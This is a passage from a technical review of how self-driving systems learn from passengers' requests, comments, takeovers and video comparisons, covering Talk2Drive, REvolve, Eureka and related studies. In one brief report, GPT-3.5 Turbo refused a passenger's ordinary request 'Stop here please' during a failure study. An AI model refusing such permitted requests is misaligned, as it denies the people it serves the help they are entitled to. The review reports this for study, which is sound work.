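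Ma and colleagues don't discuss the clearest effects in the last column. With feedback from 100 scenes of practice with a human critic, Llama 2 completed about half as many tasks as it did with three fixed examples written by a competent programmer, and PaLM 2 also completed far fewer. Chance is very unlikely to explain either result. Both models still did better with feedback than with no examples at all.

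Llama 2's results without examples suggest a reason, since they are almost identical to those of a simple rule-based driver that ignores the instructions. *LaMPilot* hands the car to an autopilot when a program fails to run, so most of Llama 2's programs were probably broken and the autopilot was driving. A passenger's remark that the car failed to overtake would not help a model fix a Python error, but an example of working code would. Every model also practised on the same number of scenes, so one that rarely wrote an acceptable program would have had few to reuse, whereas practice in the CARLA experiment continued until there were 50 programs.

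Current models write much better code than Llama 2, so this problem has mostly gone away for large models. It could still affect small models that have to run on a car's own computer.

### Correcting a proposal before the car moves

In all these experiments, the car has to drive badly before anyone can correct it. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) lets the user object earlier. Its language model, GPT-4o-mini, adjusts the settings of a motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, instead of writing a driving program.

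Their planner repeatedly generates many possible sequences of steering and acceleration, predicts where each would take the car, and gives each a cost. In simplified form, the cost of sequence *k* is

S_k = ω_t · C_tracking + ω_s · C_speed + ω_st · C_steering + C_control + C_risk,

where the terms penalise straying from the intended path, departing from the target speed, steering sharply, moving abruptly and risking a collision. The planner then averages the sequences, giving much more influence to the cheap ones, carries out the first action of the result, and starts again. The weights determine the driving style. If ω_s is large compared with the others, for instance, the car will accept sharper steering to keep up its speed.

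The language model sets six such weights, each up to 10, and chooses the target speed. The software divides each weight by the average of all six, so only their relative sizes matter. Before anything changes, the user reads a plain-language description of the new behaviour and can accept it or object. If the user objects, the model revises its proposal.

In one example, the user says, "I am running super late, be super fast." The model proposes quicker acceleration, sharper turns and a higher target speed. The user then tells it to keep things safe because there is a lot of traffic, and the model puts more weight on avoiding collisions.

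Martinez-Baselga and colleagues compared correcting a proposal with letting the first request take effect and then making the second. Across four pairs of requests, the two procedures led to similar settings. Of the 24 weights, 14 were identical and the other ten differed by a single step. The one notable difference was in the example above, where the target speed was 12 m/s when the user corrected the proposal and 15 m/s when the user made two requests in turn. The timing of the correction therefore seems to matter little to the final settings, though correcting early spares the passenger a drive with the wrong ones.

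An early correction depends on the description matching the drive, though, and the measurements give some reason to doubt that it does. After "I'm feeling dizzy", the model promised a smoother ride and increased the penalty on acceleration. The car's average acceleration in the test, a merge into moving traffic, was 0.25 m/s², compared with 0.22 after the passenger felt better and asked for normal driving. "Be conservative" produced the same average acceleration, 0.28 m/s², as "We are very late, please be quick." Martinez-Baselga and colleagues nevertheless report that requests for comfort lowered acceleration. The differences are small, and the surrounding traffic probably determined much of the car's movement. But a user who had approved the description would have discovered any mismatch only by riding in the car. The study reports no participants, so it can't show whether real passengers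 would have noticed.

In a further test, the researchers gave the model a false description, which stated that the car had safely joined its lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. They used the resulting settings before the car had merged, and it crashed. This happened even though the planner had a separate, very heavy penalty for any path with a collision probability above 5%, which the language model could not change.

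The language model in these systems still has to guess how large a change should be, as GPT-4 did when it chose 90% and then 70%. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, avoid this by testing planner settings in advance. They ran many combinations in simulation, grouped them by the lane changes they produced, and ranked them by intensity within aggressive, normal and conservative styles. The language model only has to match a remark to a style, and the software applies settings whose effects are already known. However, the system can handle a much narrower range of requests. A passenger can ask for gentler lane changes, but there is no setting to adjust in response to a complaint about one left turn.

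## Feedback from drivers in real cars: Talk2Drive and takeovers

SurrealDriver and the code-writing agent in CARLA drove only in simulators. In a real car, the person on board can correct the driving by speaking or by taking the wheel. Researchers at Purdue University built Talk2Drive, which uses what people say. Other groups train driving networks on takeovers.

### From a spoken request to a driving setting

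In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) installed Talk2Drive in a 2019 Lexus that a computer can steer, accelerate and brake. A person in the car says the keyword "command" and makes a request, such as "Could you drive more conservatively?" Whisper, a speech-recognition program, turns the request into text. Software adds the weather, the speed limit and the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, and sends everything to GPT-4 over the internet.

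GPT-4 replies with a short program that sets a target speed and adjusts the pure pursuit controller. This controller picks a point on the planned path some distance ahead and steers along an arc towards it. The curvature of the arc is

κ = 2 sin α / l,

where α is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the point, and *l* is the look-ahead distance. For the same angle, doubling *l* halves the curvature, so the car corrects its course more gently but may cut corners. Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* therefore describes the language models as assisting the car's existing features, not driving it.

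The program must pass two safety checks before the car runs it. If the format is invalid, the car does nothing. If a setting looks unsafe for the situation, the software blocks the program. Cui and colleagues' only example is a target speed above the speed limit, which is easy to detect. They don't explain how the check would catch a speed that is below the limit but too fast for a tight bend.

After the trip, the driver can use the keyword "evaluate" to comment on the drive. Talk2Drive saves the comment in the driver's memory profile with the request and the program, and gives GPT-4 this history with the next request. In the published example, a driver on the way to urgent care found the car a little too fast. The next time that driver is in a hurry, GPT-4 can increase the speed by less.

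If someone has reacted differently to similar requests, GPT-4 gives priority to the latest reaction. This lets the car adapt when a person's preferences change, but one remark made in a bad mood can also outweigh several earlier ones. *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, capped the input at 512 tokens. Each record includes a program, so that limit probably leaves room for only a handful of trips.

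### Fewer takeovers than with keywords

The researchers tested highway and intersection driving at a proving ground in Columbus, Indiana. They also tested the car in a stadium car park, on a loop of about 300 m with a speed limit of 15 km/h.

The Talk2Drive paper does not report how many people took part. It describes the group as 61.4% male and 28.6% female, which adds up to only 90%. If 61.4 is a misprint for 71.4, the shares are five-sevenths and two-sevenths, so there were probably seven participants or a small multiple of seven. A follow-up study with seven participants, *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reports the same two percentages. The average age was about 26 or 27 in both studies.

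On each trip, the participant spoke either to Talk2Drive or to a simple program that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". The researchers chose the system at random and did not tell the participant which one. Participants took over when they found the driving unsatisfactory, and the takeover rate is the share of trips on which they did so. The table gives the rate with the keyword program, then with Talk2Drive.

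| Type of request | Example | Highway | Intersection | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Drive as fast as you can." | 33% → 7% | 33% → 11% | 7% → 0% |
| Strong hint | "You are driving too conservatively." | 63% → 20% | 71% → 29% | 20% → 0% |
| Mild hint | "I feel a bit motion-sick right now." | 77% → 31% | 48% → 21% | 67% → 24% |

The takeover rate fell in all nine cases. Cui and colleagues report an overall reduction of 75.9%. The simple average of the nine rates fell from 47% to 16%, a reduction of 66%. Unequal numbers of trips across the cases could explain why the two reductions differ.

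The strong hints are critiques, so these results show that a language model can act on a critique during the drive. But the keyword program was a weak baseline, since it could not interpret a remark about motion sickness. The table reports how well the car responded to a request, not whether it learned from the comments people made after earlier trips.

A low takeover rate also does not mean that the driving was safe. On trips where the car did not yield at the intersection, the time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles continue as they are) was 0.94 seconds. Cui and colleagues set 1.5 seconds as the minimum a person needs to take over and brake, but they wrongly report these trips as above it. Human drivers who did not yield were also below this minimum, at 1.14 seconds. A participant who had asked for assertive driving may have been satisfied in either case.

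### Misheard and misunderstood remarks

Spoken feedback can be changed or lost before it reaches the language model. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive's published code with four language models and the memory switched off, speaking 30 requests into a laptop. In one run, Whisper dropped the first word of "You drive too aggressively", which turned the complaint into the instruction "drive too aggressively". The language model still picked the script for adjusting speed. In another run, "Slow down and move to the right lane" produced no text, and the model chose a change to the left lane.

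GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused the request "Stop here please." Feakins and colleagues were looking for possible failures and caution that 30 requests cannot show how often such failures occur. All four models are now outdated, but a newer one could still only ask the driver to repeat a sentence that the speech recognition had lost.

A model can misjudge what the driver wants even when it has the right words. Cui and colleagues compared four models in the car park. Given a mild hint from drivers with a moderate style, three raised the speed by about 35%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered it by 38.5%. GPT-4 was the most consistent, and the team used it for the takeover tests.

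### What the memory added

The Purdue group compared Talk2Drive with and without its memory in the car park, where the system adjusted only the speed. With the memory, takeover rates for the three drivers with results fell from 14% to 7%, from 23% to 8% and from 29% to 18%.

The earlier version of the study gives the same figures for types of driver (aggressive, moderate and conservative), so each row may describe a small group instead of one person. It also gives the takeover rates at the car's default speed, which were 71%, 57% and 43%. Responding to spoken requests therefore reduced the rates by 57, 34 and 14 percentage points, and the memory reduced them by a further 7, 15 and 11. For the conservative driver or drivers, the memory reduced the rate by nearly as much as responding to requests did.

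The number of trips was probably small. If each driver made as many trips with the memory as without it, the smallest counts that fit the takeover rates are 10 takeovers in 44 trips without it and 5 in 44 with it. With those counts, a drop at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the memory had no effect. Larger numbers of trips would also fit the rates and would make the evidence stronger.

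The follow-up study offers somewhat better evidence. It ran a smaller model, which could also interpret camera images, on the car's own computer. Seven participants each gave at least five instructions in each of three manoeuvres. For every instruction, they made one trip with the model and one with the controller's standard settings, without knowing which was which. The published takeover rates are consistent with 24 takeovers in 105 trips with the standard settings and 7 in 105 with the model.

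Three people then tested the follow-up system's memory. The takeover rate was 44.4% with the standard settings, 24.4% with the model alone and 6.7% with the model and memory together. These rates fit 20, 11 and 3 takeovers in 45 trips each, and a drop as large as the one from 11 to 3 would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. However, Cui and colleagues added the memory partly to make up for the small model's weaker reasoning. Earlier trips may have helped simply as examples of sensible settings, much as stored programs helped GPT-4 in CARLA.

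Neither test isolates the value of the drivers' comments, because switching off the memory also removes the old requests and settings. If a driver asks for more speed on every trip, a model can infer the preference from the requests alone. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the comments by removing only them from the memory.

The memory also leaves out takeovers, although the researchers count each one against the car. It stores only the request, the settings and the spoken comment, so Talk2Drive can't learn from a takeover if the driver says nothing afterwards.

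### Turning one takeover into several comparisons

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to train a network to copy what the driver did. But when drivers intervene early, as they should, the recordings show good driving from fairly safe positions and little about how to recover from dangerous ones, which the network may get into when it drives alone.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gets more out of each takeover by predicting what would have happened without it. Both this paper and *Improving While Deployed* train driving networks rather than language models. These networks turn information about the surroundings into steering and acceleration or a planned path, and they cannot use spoken remarks.

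In Cai and colleagues' system, a person watches the car drive in a simulator. Once a second, the software predicts where the car would go if it kept repeating its current action, and shows this path as a row of dots. If the dots reach another car, the person can take control with a gamepad before a collision.

Suppose the network is driving straight towards a parked truck and the person steers left. The system records that steering left is better than going straight at the car's present position. It also assumes that steering left would have been better at the next few predicted positions, each a little closer to the truck. The best setting used four predicted positions, a tenth of a second apart, so a correction at one instant produces five comparisons.

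The network trains on these comparisons while also learning to copy the person's driving. For each comparison, it tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(β log π(a⁺) − β log π(a⁻)),

where π(a⁺) is the probability it gives to the person's action, π(a⁻) is the probability it gives to its own rejected action, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry formula, so this is preference optimisation applied to single driving actions.

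The assumption about future positions becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. A gentle turn to the left may be right now but much too weak half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove that, if β is small enough and under some further assumptions, the gap between the person's performance and the network's is of the order

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε measures the network's error in fitting the comparisons, and δ_pref measures how often the assumed corrections differ from what the person would really do. δ_dist measures how much the situations in the comparisons differ from those that arise when the network drives alone. Predicting further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref, so the best distance balances the two. In the driving experiments, success rose as the number of predicted positions increased from two to four, and eventually fell as it increased further.

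With real people, training took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, and the person drove for 2,900 of those steps. The network then completed 76% of its test drives without help, compared with 95% for a human driver. The best earlier method completed 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human driving. A network trained only to copy 20,000 steps of human driving completed none of its test drives.

In further tests with a network as the expert, both parts of a takeover mattered. The full method succeeded on 81% of drives, compared with 42% without the comparisons and 4% without copying the expert's driving. The signal that the network's own action was wrong helped a great deal, but only when combined with a demonstration of what to do instead.

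The 12-minute figure is encouraging, but the person had to watch the screen throughout. The five participants were also a favourable group, since they were students with driving licences and video-game experience who practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Cai and colleagues assume that such a person always knows the right correction and performs it accurately, but they acknowledge that real corrections can be worse.

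### When the driver intervenes too late

On real roads, drivers sometimes brake late or take over when the car was about to do something reasonable. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Improving While Deployed* to account for such mistakes. They collected 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover, about 186 hours of driving in total.

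Their network plans 6 seconds ahead, so simply copying recorded paths is risky. A path recorded from 4 seconds before a takeover contains 4 seconds of the car's own driving, followed by 2 seconds of the driver's correction. A network that copies this path learns to make the mistake first and correct it afterwards.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a recorded 6-second path as a negative example if a takeover occurs during it. They treat normal driving and the driver's own driving after a takeover as examples to follow. A second network learns from these recordings to score paths. It chooses among the recorded path, the driving network's own plans, random variations of those plans, and versions of the driver's correction that start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. An earlier version of the same braking may score best if the driver braked too late, and one of the driving network's original plans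 may score best if the driver had no good reason to take over.

For a negative example, the scoring network reduces the loss

log(1 + e^(s_rec − s_alt)),

where s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is a kind of average score for the alternatives. This loss treats the takeover as a vote for "something else" over what happened. Cai and colleagues' method also treats the driver's exact correction as the right answer.

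The last step retrains the part of the driving network that plans the path. Within the 6-second window, another path replaces the recorded one only if it scores clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases.

The group tested the network in scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original network passed 416 of 587 scenes, or 70.9%. Copying the takeover recordings raised this to 75.3%, and the new method raised it to 81.6%. In a separate comparison, success fell from 81.4% to 77.2% without the negative examples. It fell further, to 76.3%, when the scoring network learned from pairs that treated the recorded takeover path as the better one, so it was better not to assume that the real drivers' recorded responses were right.

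To pass a scene, the car had to produce valid paths and avoid hitting vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. Surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements and did not react to the car. The results are good evidence of fewer crashes in difficult moments, but they do not show that drivers would take over less often. Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, and a car can miss its turn without hitting anything.

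Takeovers can also improve an agent built on a language model without changing the model. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, let people correct several agents in CARLA with a keyboard. A small network learned what the people did and the probability *P* that they would take over. The car then carries out a mixture of the two sets of controls:

action = *P* × learned human action + (1 − *P*) × agent's action.

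This raised the driving score of LMDrive, an agent built on a language model, by 32%. But mixing the controls is risky. If LMDrive would pass an obstacle on the right and a person would pass it on the left, an equal mixture steers straight at it.

### Small complaints, urgent faults and silence

A passenger who finds a left turn slightly too fast will probably comment or say nothing rather than take over. Comments are therefore better for identifying faults of comfort and style, while takeovers mostly happen when a fault is dangerous or sends the car the wrong way. A passenger in the back seat can comment but cannot take over. Talk2Drive's participants did take over because of the speed, but they were on test tracks and the researchers had told them they could take over. They might have tolerated more in ordinary traffic.

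Comments and takeovers both depend on what the driver notices. If the car nearly hits a cyclist in its blind spot and the driver doesn't look, neither kind of feedback will record it.

Commenting takes only a few seconds and can wait until the end of the trip, but people have to remember to do it and find the words. A takeover requires attention throughout the drive and a quick reaction, but drivers who already have to supervise their cars do no extra work for the researchers when they take over. This let Ren and colleagues gather thousands of corrections from a fleet, while each Talk2Drive profile contains a few remarks from one person.

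Most driving produces no feedback of either kind, and the systems handle this differently. Talk2Drive updates its memory when the person gives an evaluation, and Cai and colleagues' network trains only on the moments when someone intervened. Ren and colleagues use normal driving as an example to follow, which comes close to treating a lack of feedback as approval.

This labelling can go wrong when a fault builds up slowly. Suppose a car starts following a lorry too closely 20 seconds before the driver brakes. Only the last 6 seconds before the takeover count as negative, so the network receives the first 14 seconds of tailgating as examples of good driving. The driver may have braked late because they were looking elsewhere, or because they disliked the tailgating all along but hoped the car would drop back.

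For the same reason, a takeover rate of 7% does not mean people were happy with the other 93% of trips. In the follow-up to Talk2Drive, Cui and colleagues also asked participants to rate every trip, including those without a takeover, from 1 to 5 for trust, reliability and how well the driving suited them.

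## Comparisons and comments used together: REvolve

Talk2Drive learned from what people said but not from their takeovers. Rishi Hazra, Alkis Sygkounas and colleagues at Örebro University in Sweden designed *REvolve* to collect two forms of feedback on the same drives. Raters watch a pair of videos, choose the better drive, and mark what was good or bad about the driving. GPT-4 uses their answers to rewrite the reward functions from which driving policies learn. The group released the system in June 2024 and published an extended version at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, adding longer runs and two tasks for simulated robots.

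### One generation

The car must drive through a simulated city in AirSim for 1,000 time steps. The drive ends early if the car collides with something or breaks the speed limits. GPT-4 receives a task description and a list of quantities it can use, such as the car's speed, its distance from the centre of the road, its recent steering and the free distance ahead. Hazra and colleagues gave these variables unusual names and never mentioned AirSim, so that GPT-4 could not recall a reward function already published for that simulator.

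GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each a short Python program that adds up several components. A separate policy trains on each one for 500,000 steps. Each policy receives a camera image and a few sensor readings, and chooses among 66 combinations of steering and throttle.

In each generation, ten raters each watch 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of the trained policies driving. For each pair, they pick the better drive or call it a tie, and tick boxes for the aspects of driving that were satisfactory or needed work. That makes 200 comparisons per generation and 1,400 over all seven.

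The comparisons give each reward function a fitness score. REvolve divides the functions into 13 groups and adds a new one to its group only if it scores at least as high as the group's average. Requiring a new function to beat the group's best would discard functions that are mediocre overall but contain one good component.

For the next generation, the software picks parents at random, favouring reward functions with high scores. About half the time, GPT-4 changes one component of a single parent (mutation). Otherwise it combines the best components of two parents (crossover). The comparisons therefore help determine which reward functions survive and become parents. The ticks are included in GPT-4's prompt and influence how it changes them.

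Training one generation took about 50 hours on 16 data-centre processors, so a full run of seven generations takes about two weeks. Rating takes much less time. If raters watch the two videos in each pair one after the other, 1,400 pairs take 23 to 31 hours of viewing, shared among ten people per generation. Because training requires so much computing, Hazra and colleagues ran each method only twice, with different random seeds. Progress had levelled off by the fifth generation, so future users could probably stop there and save about 100 hours.

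### What a ticked box leaves out

People tick items rather than write or say anything, but *REvolve* describes the ticks as natural language feedback. The software puts the ticked items into a fixed template, which gives GPT-4 a list of positive aspects and a list of negative ones. In the published example, the positive aspects are collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed, and the handling of intersections and turns, and the only negative one is smooth steering.

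This feedback falls between a rating and a critique. If a rater can mark each of those five aspects as good or bad or leave it blank, the answer carries at most 5 × log₂ 3, or about 7.9 bits, compared with at most 1.6 bits for a choice between two drives with ties allowed. The ticks identify the kind of fault but not where it happened or how severe it was, so a rater who saw the car swerve at one junction can only tick the same box as a rater who saw it wobble gently all the way.

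GPT-4 had to guess which of these the raters meant. The old reward function measured how much the recent steering varied, *s*, and gave a bonus of

e^(−T · s / 0.1),

where *T* sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. GPT-4 decided to square the variation, which changed the bonus to

e^(−T · (s / 0.1)²).

With *T* = 1, the bonus for slight variation (*s* = 0.05) rises from 0.61 to 0.78, and the bonus for erratic steering (*s* = 0.2) falls from 0.14 to 0.02. GPT-4's stated reason was to tolerate natural small corrections and punish large swings. The change is sensible if the raters had seen swerving, but it makes the problem worse if they had disliked a constant slight wobble, because the car now gets a larger bonus while wobbling.

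The new formula also gives a policy that steers very erratically almost no extra reward for steering a little less erratically. At *s* = 0.3, the old bonus was 0.05 and the new one is 0.0001. GPT-4 had expected squaring to give the policy a clearer signal to learn from, but it weakens the signal when steering is very erratic.

Like ratings, ticked boxes have the advantage that researchers can count them. If eight of ten raters tick a lack of smooth steering as a fault, the problem is probably real. Hazra and colleagues nevertheless list more open-ended feedback as a topic for future work.

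### Turning choices into scores

The comparisons become fitness scores through the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for ranking chess players. Every policy starts with 1500 points. Before policy A meets policy B, the formula predicts A's share of the wins from their current ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

After the rater chooses, A's rating becomes

R_A + K · (S_A − E_A),

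where S_A is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Hazra and colleagues set K to 32.

Two new policies both start at 1500, so each has a predicted 0.5 chance of winning. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1516, while the loser drops to 1484. If the same two meet again, the leader's predicted chance of winning is about 55%. It would gain only 14.5 points from a second win and lose 17.5 from a defeat.

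The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, so a lead of 1 in a Bradley-Terry reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an influential paper on learning from choices between short clips, drew the same comparison with Elo. REvolve skips that paper's step of training a separate model to predict people's choices, because it uses the ratings directly as fitness scores.

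The 2017 paper also assumed that raters make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right choice is. Elo ratings don't include this assumption. If a rater clicks the wrong video when comparing a strong policy with one rated 200 points lower, the strong policy loses 24 points, 50% more than it would lose against an equally rated policy.

### Why not marks out of ten?

Hazra and colleagues ask raters to choose between drives instead of scoring them because choices reduce individual bias. A strict rater may score a drive 4 and a lenient rater may score it 7, even though both prefer it to the same alternative.

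Choices should also stay valid for longer than scores, because a rater's standards may shift as the policies improve. In the first generation, a car that stays on the road for half a minute may get an 8. By the fifth generation, when every car manages that, the same drive might get a 5. A choice between two drives depends much less, if at all, on what else the rater has become used to, so researchers can keep using old comparisons when new policies arrive.

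Both points matter in a process that runs over seven generations, but choosing between two videos yields at most 1.6 bits of information, while scoring each out of ten could yield up to 6.6 in total. Comparisons are better only if scores are so inconsistent that most of that extra information is lost.

Comparisons also can't show that both drives were bad. Because the winner gains the points the loser loses, the average rating stays at 1500 however much the driving improves. Ratings can show progress from one generation to the next only if some pairs compare new policies with old ones. For the same reason, a rating of 1575 is meaningful only within the group of policies being compared.

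### Eureka and the final ranking

REvolve's main baseline was *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method for writing reward functions. Eureka also had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round, but kept only the best and asked for 16 variations on it. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83%. GPT-4 received automatic feedback, consisting of a fitness score calculated by a formula and figures showing how each component of the reward changed during training.

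*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) objects that Eureka depends on someone having already supplied that formula. A formula is easy enough to write for spinning a pen but much harder to write for good driving, which is why Hazra and colleagues wanted people to judge the driving.

They tested both search methods with both kinds of feedback. In the automatic versions, the fitness score came from a formula based on collisions, speed and distance covered, and training statistics replaced the ticks. They also included a person driving in a simulator with a steering wheel, and a reward function based on established practice, whose weights they had tuned by exhaustive search. Held-out raters then compared the drives.

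The table gives the Elo ratings from the 2025 version and the share of comparisons that REvolve should win against each rival at those ratings. The last column gives scores on the fitness formula from the 2024 version, based on one run of each method.

| Driver | Elo rating | REvolve's expected wins | Fitness formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1586 | 48% | 0.90 |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | – | 0.84 |
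| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 57% | 0.81 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 61% | 0.72 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 72% | 0.70 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 74% | 0.65 |

REvolve's lead of 76 points over Eureka means that raters would still prefer Eureka's drive in about two comparisons out of five. With 11 points between REvolve and the human driver, raters would prefer each about equally often. That is a good result for videos of about half a minute, but it does not establish that the policy drives as safely as a person, because a policy that crashes every few minutes could look excellent in most clips of that length.

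The ratings are also noisy. With K at 32, the gap between the ratings of two equally good policies keeps changing as results come in, with a long-run standard deviation of about 76 points. Averaging over different orders of the same comparisons would remove some of this noise. The 2024 version of *REvolve* had its own ranking, in which the method led its automatic version by only 16 points, the amount a policy gains from one win against an equally rated opponent, and trailed the human driver by 61. The policies had changed by 2025, so noise may not explain all of the difference between the two rankings, but no single gap is reliable.

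The order of the drivers is more reliable than the gaps between them. Both rankings put the drivers they share in the same order. The 2025 version also tested a simulated humanoid learning to run and a robotic hand learning to open a door. In these two tasks and in driving, raters preferred the results of human feedback to those of automatic feedback with both search methods. If the source of the feedback made no difference, all six comparisons would favour human feedback only about one time in 64.

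The choice of search method still influenced the driving more than human feedback did. On the fitness formula, human feedback added 0.03 for REvolve and 0.02 for Eureka, while switching from Eureka's search to REvolve's added 0.11 or 0.12. The two effects were closer in size when raters compared the driving, with human feedback adding 46 or 88 Elo points and the better search 76 or 118. It makes sense that human feedback counts for more when people do the judging. Its benefit on the formula is more surprising, because the automatic versions were optimising that same formula and should have had the advantage.

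### Inside the winning formula

The reward functions are ordinary code, so people can inspect them and change them if needed. The project page for *REvolve* describes this as a safety benefit, and the best function from the driving task shows why.

That function gives −100 for a collision and −10 for driving slower than 4.5 m/s. Otherwise it adds three components: speed, staying near the centre of the road (up to 1), and smooth steering (up to 0.5). The speed component is between 1.5 and 1.8 at 9 to 10.5 m/s, and about 0.24 at other speeds. The last step limits the total to between −1 and 1.

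That last step cancels much of the effect of the earlier ones. At 9 to 10.5 m/s, the speed the researchers wanted, the speed component alone exceeds the maximum of 1, so the car receives full reward no matter how much it weaves or how far it strays from the centre. The penalties of −100 and −10 both become −1, so at any single step a crash is penalized no more than crawling. Training still discourages crashes, because a crash ends the drive and forfeits all later reward.

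The best function from the automatic version has a similar flaw. It gives full reward whenever the road is clear for 20 m ahead and the car is moving at at least 4.5 m/s. Raters may have preferred the other policy simply because its reward function held it to a steady speed.

This makes it hard to credit the ticks with the result. Raters could mark a lack of smooth steering as a fault, and GPT-4 could adjust the smoothness component in response, but in the winning function that component had no effect at the target speed. The ticks could have helped in other ways, for instance by leading GPT-4 to better speed components. An engineer reading the code could have quickly fixed the flaw by removing the limit or scaling the components to fit within it.

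### Two new environments

Hazra and colleagues also tested the winning reward functions in two AirSim environments not used in the search. One had lane markings, a different landscape and similar traffic. The other had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring. They trained new policies from scratch in each environment and collected no new feedback, so the test covers the transfer of reward functions but not of trained policies.

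| Driver | First: fitness | First: steps out of 1,500 | Second: fitness | Second: steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 ± 297 | 0.68 | 135 ± 31 |
| Eureka | 0.73 | 759 ± 167 | 0.57 | 99 ± 28 |
| Expert-designed reward | 0.71 | 710 ± 199 | 0.48 | 71 ± 22 |

In the first environment, the policy trained with REvolve's reward function lasted about three-quarters of the full drive on average, compared with about half for the other two.

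In heavier traffic, all three failed. REvolve's policy lasted longest, but its drives averaged 135 steps, less than a seventh as long as the human driver lasted every time. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy failed because its vision system processes movement over time poorly and sometimes misses oncoming cars. That is plausible, since no reward function can make a policy avoid a car it does not detect.

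The fitness formula gives the human driver 0.75 and REvolve's policy 0.68, although the human finished every drive and the policy hardly got started. A formula that barely reflects such a failure is a poor measure of driving, which supports the researchers' case for using human feedback. The difference between 0.84 and 0.81 in the original environment therefore deserves little weight.

REvolve and Eureka both used human feedback in the transfer test, so REvolve's advantage there reflects its search method. There are no transfer results for REvolve with automatic feedback, so we can't tell whether the benefit of the raters' feedback carried over to the new roads.

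### Separating the choices from the ticks

Even in the original environment, the experiments cannot show which form of human feedback helped, because the automatic version replaces both at once. It uses a formula instead of the comparisons and training statistics instead of the ticks. Its lower rating could mean that people choose better parents than the formula does, that ticks guide GPT-4 better than statistics do, or that comparisons and ticks only work well together.

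Two more versions would settle this. One would use people's comparisons to choose the parents but give GPT-4 only training statistics. The other would choose parents by formula but give GPT-4 the raters' ticks. With the two existing versions, that covers every combination:

| | GPT-4 receives training statistics | GPT-4 receives ticks |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula chooses parents** | REvolve, automatic feedback | not tested |
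| **People choose parents** | not tested | REvolve, human feedback |

A useful control would replace each policy's ticks with ticks from another policy's videos. If this version did as well as the one with real ticks, the benefit would come from telling GPT-4 to change something, regardless of what the raters had marked. Another version could let raters comment freely, to find out what the boxes leave out. Two runs of each version would be too few to detect differences as small as those in the driving task. Starting with the robot tasks would be faster, since a generation there trains in about 24 hours instead of 50.

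In Eureka's experiments with automatic feedback, the average normalised score on one set of robot tasks fell by 28.6% when Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, without the figures for each component. Adding information about what went wrong therefore helped considerably more than the score alone, at least when a computer produced both.

Eureka's developers also tried human comments without comparisons. People described how a simulated humanoid's running should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward function accordingly. A large majority of 20 new users preferred the resulting runner, though it was slightly slower, to the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. Text2Reward also relies on comments, letting people without expertise watch a trained policy and describe its faults, according to the survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement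 Learning* (2025).

The best evidence on comparisons without comments comes from *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024). In each round, a language model writes six reward functions, and a person watches videos of the resulting behavior and picks the best and the worst. The model receives the reward functions behind those two videos, along with automatic training statistics, and writes six more. This is close to the missing version of REvolve, in which people choose and GPT-4 sees only statistics, but *ICPL* uses a different search method and its tasks involve robots instead of cars.

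One task was to make a humanoid jump like a real person, for which nobody had a good formula. Most of the early policies left the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. The volunteer instead chose one that never left the ground but whose movement looked like an attempt to jump with both legs. After several more rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its body before jumping. Of 20 new raters, 17 preferred this jump to the best one the model had produced without feedback, even though a volunteer had picked that one from the output of 180 reward functions.

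So raters can convey a judgement they never put into words, but only if the videos include something worth choosing. If no early policy had tried to jump with both legs, the volunteer could not have asked for that by choosing between videos, but could have described it in a single sentence. Yu and colleagues suggest letting participants explain their preferences in text as a next step.

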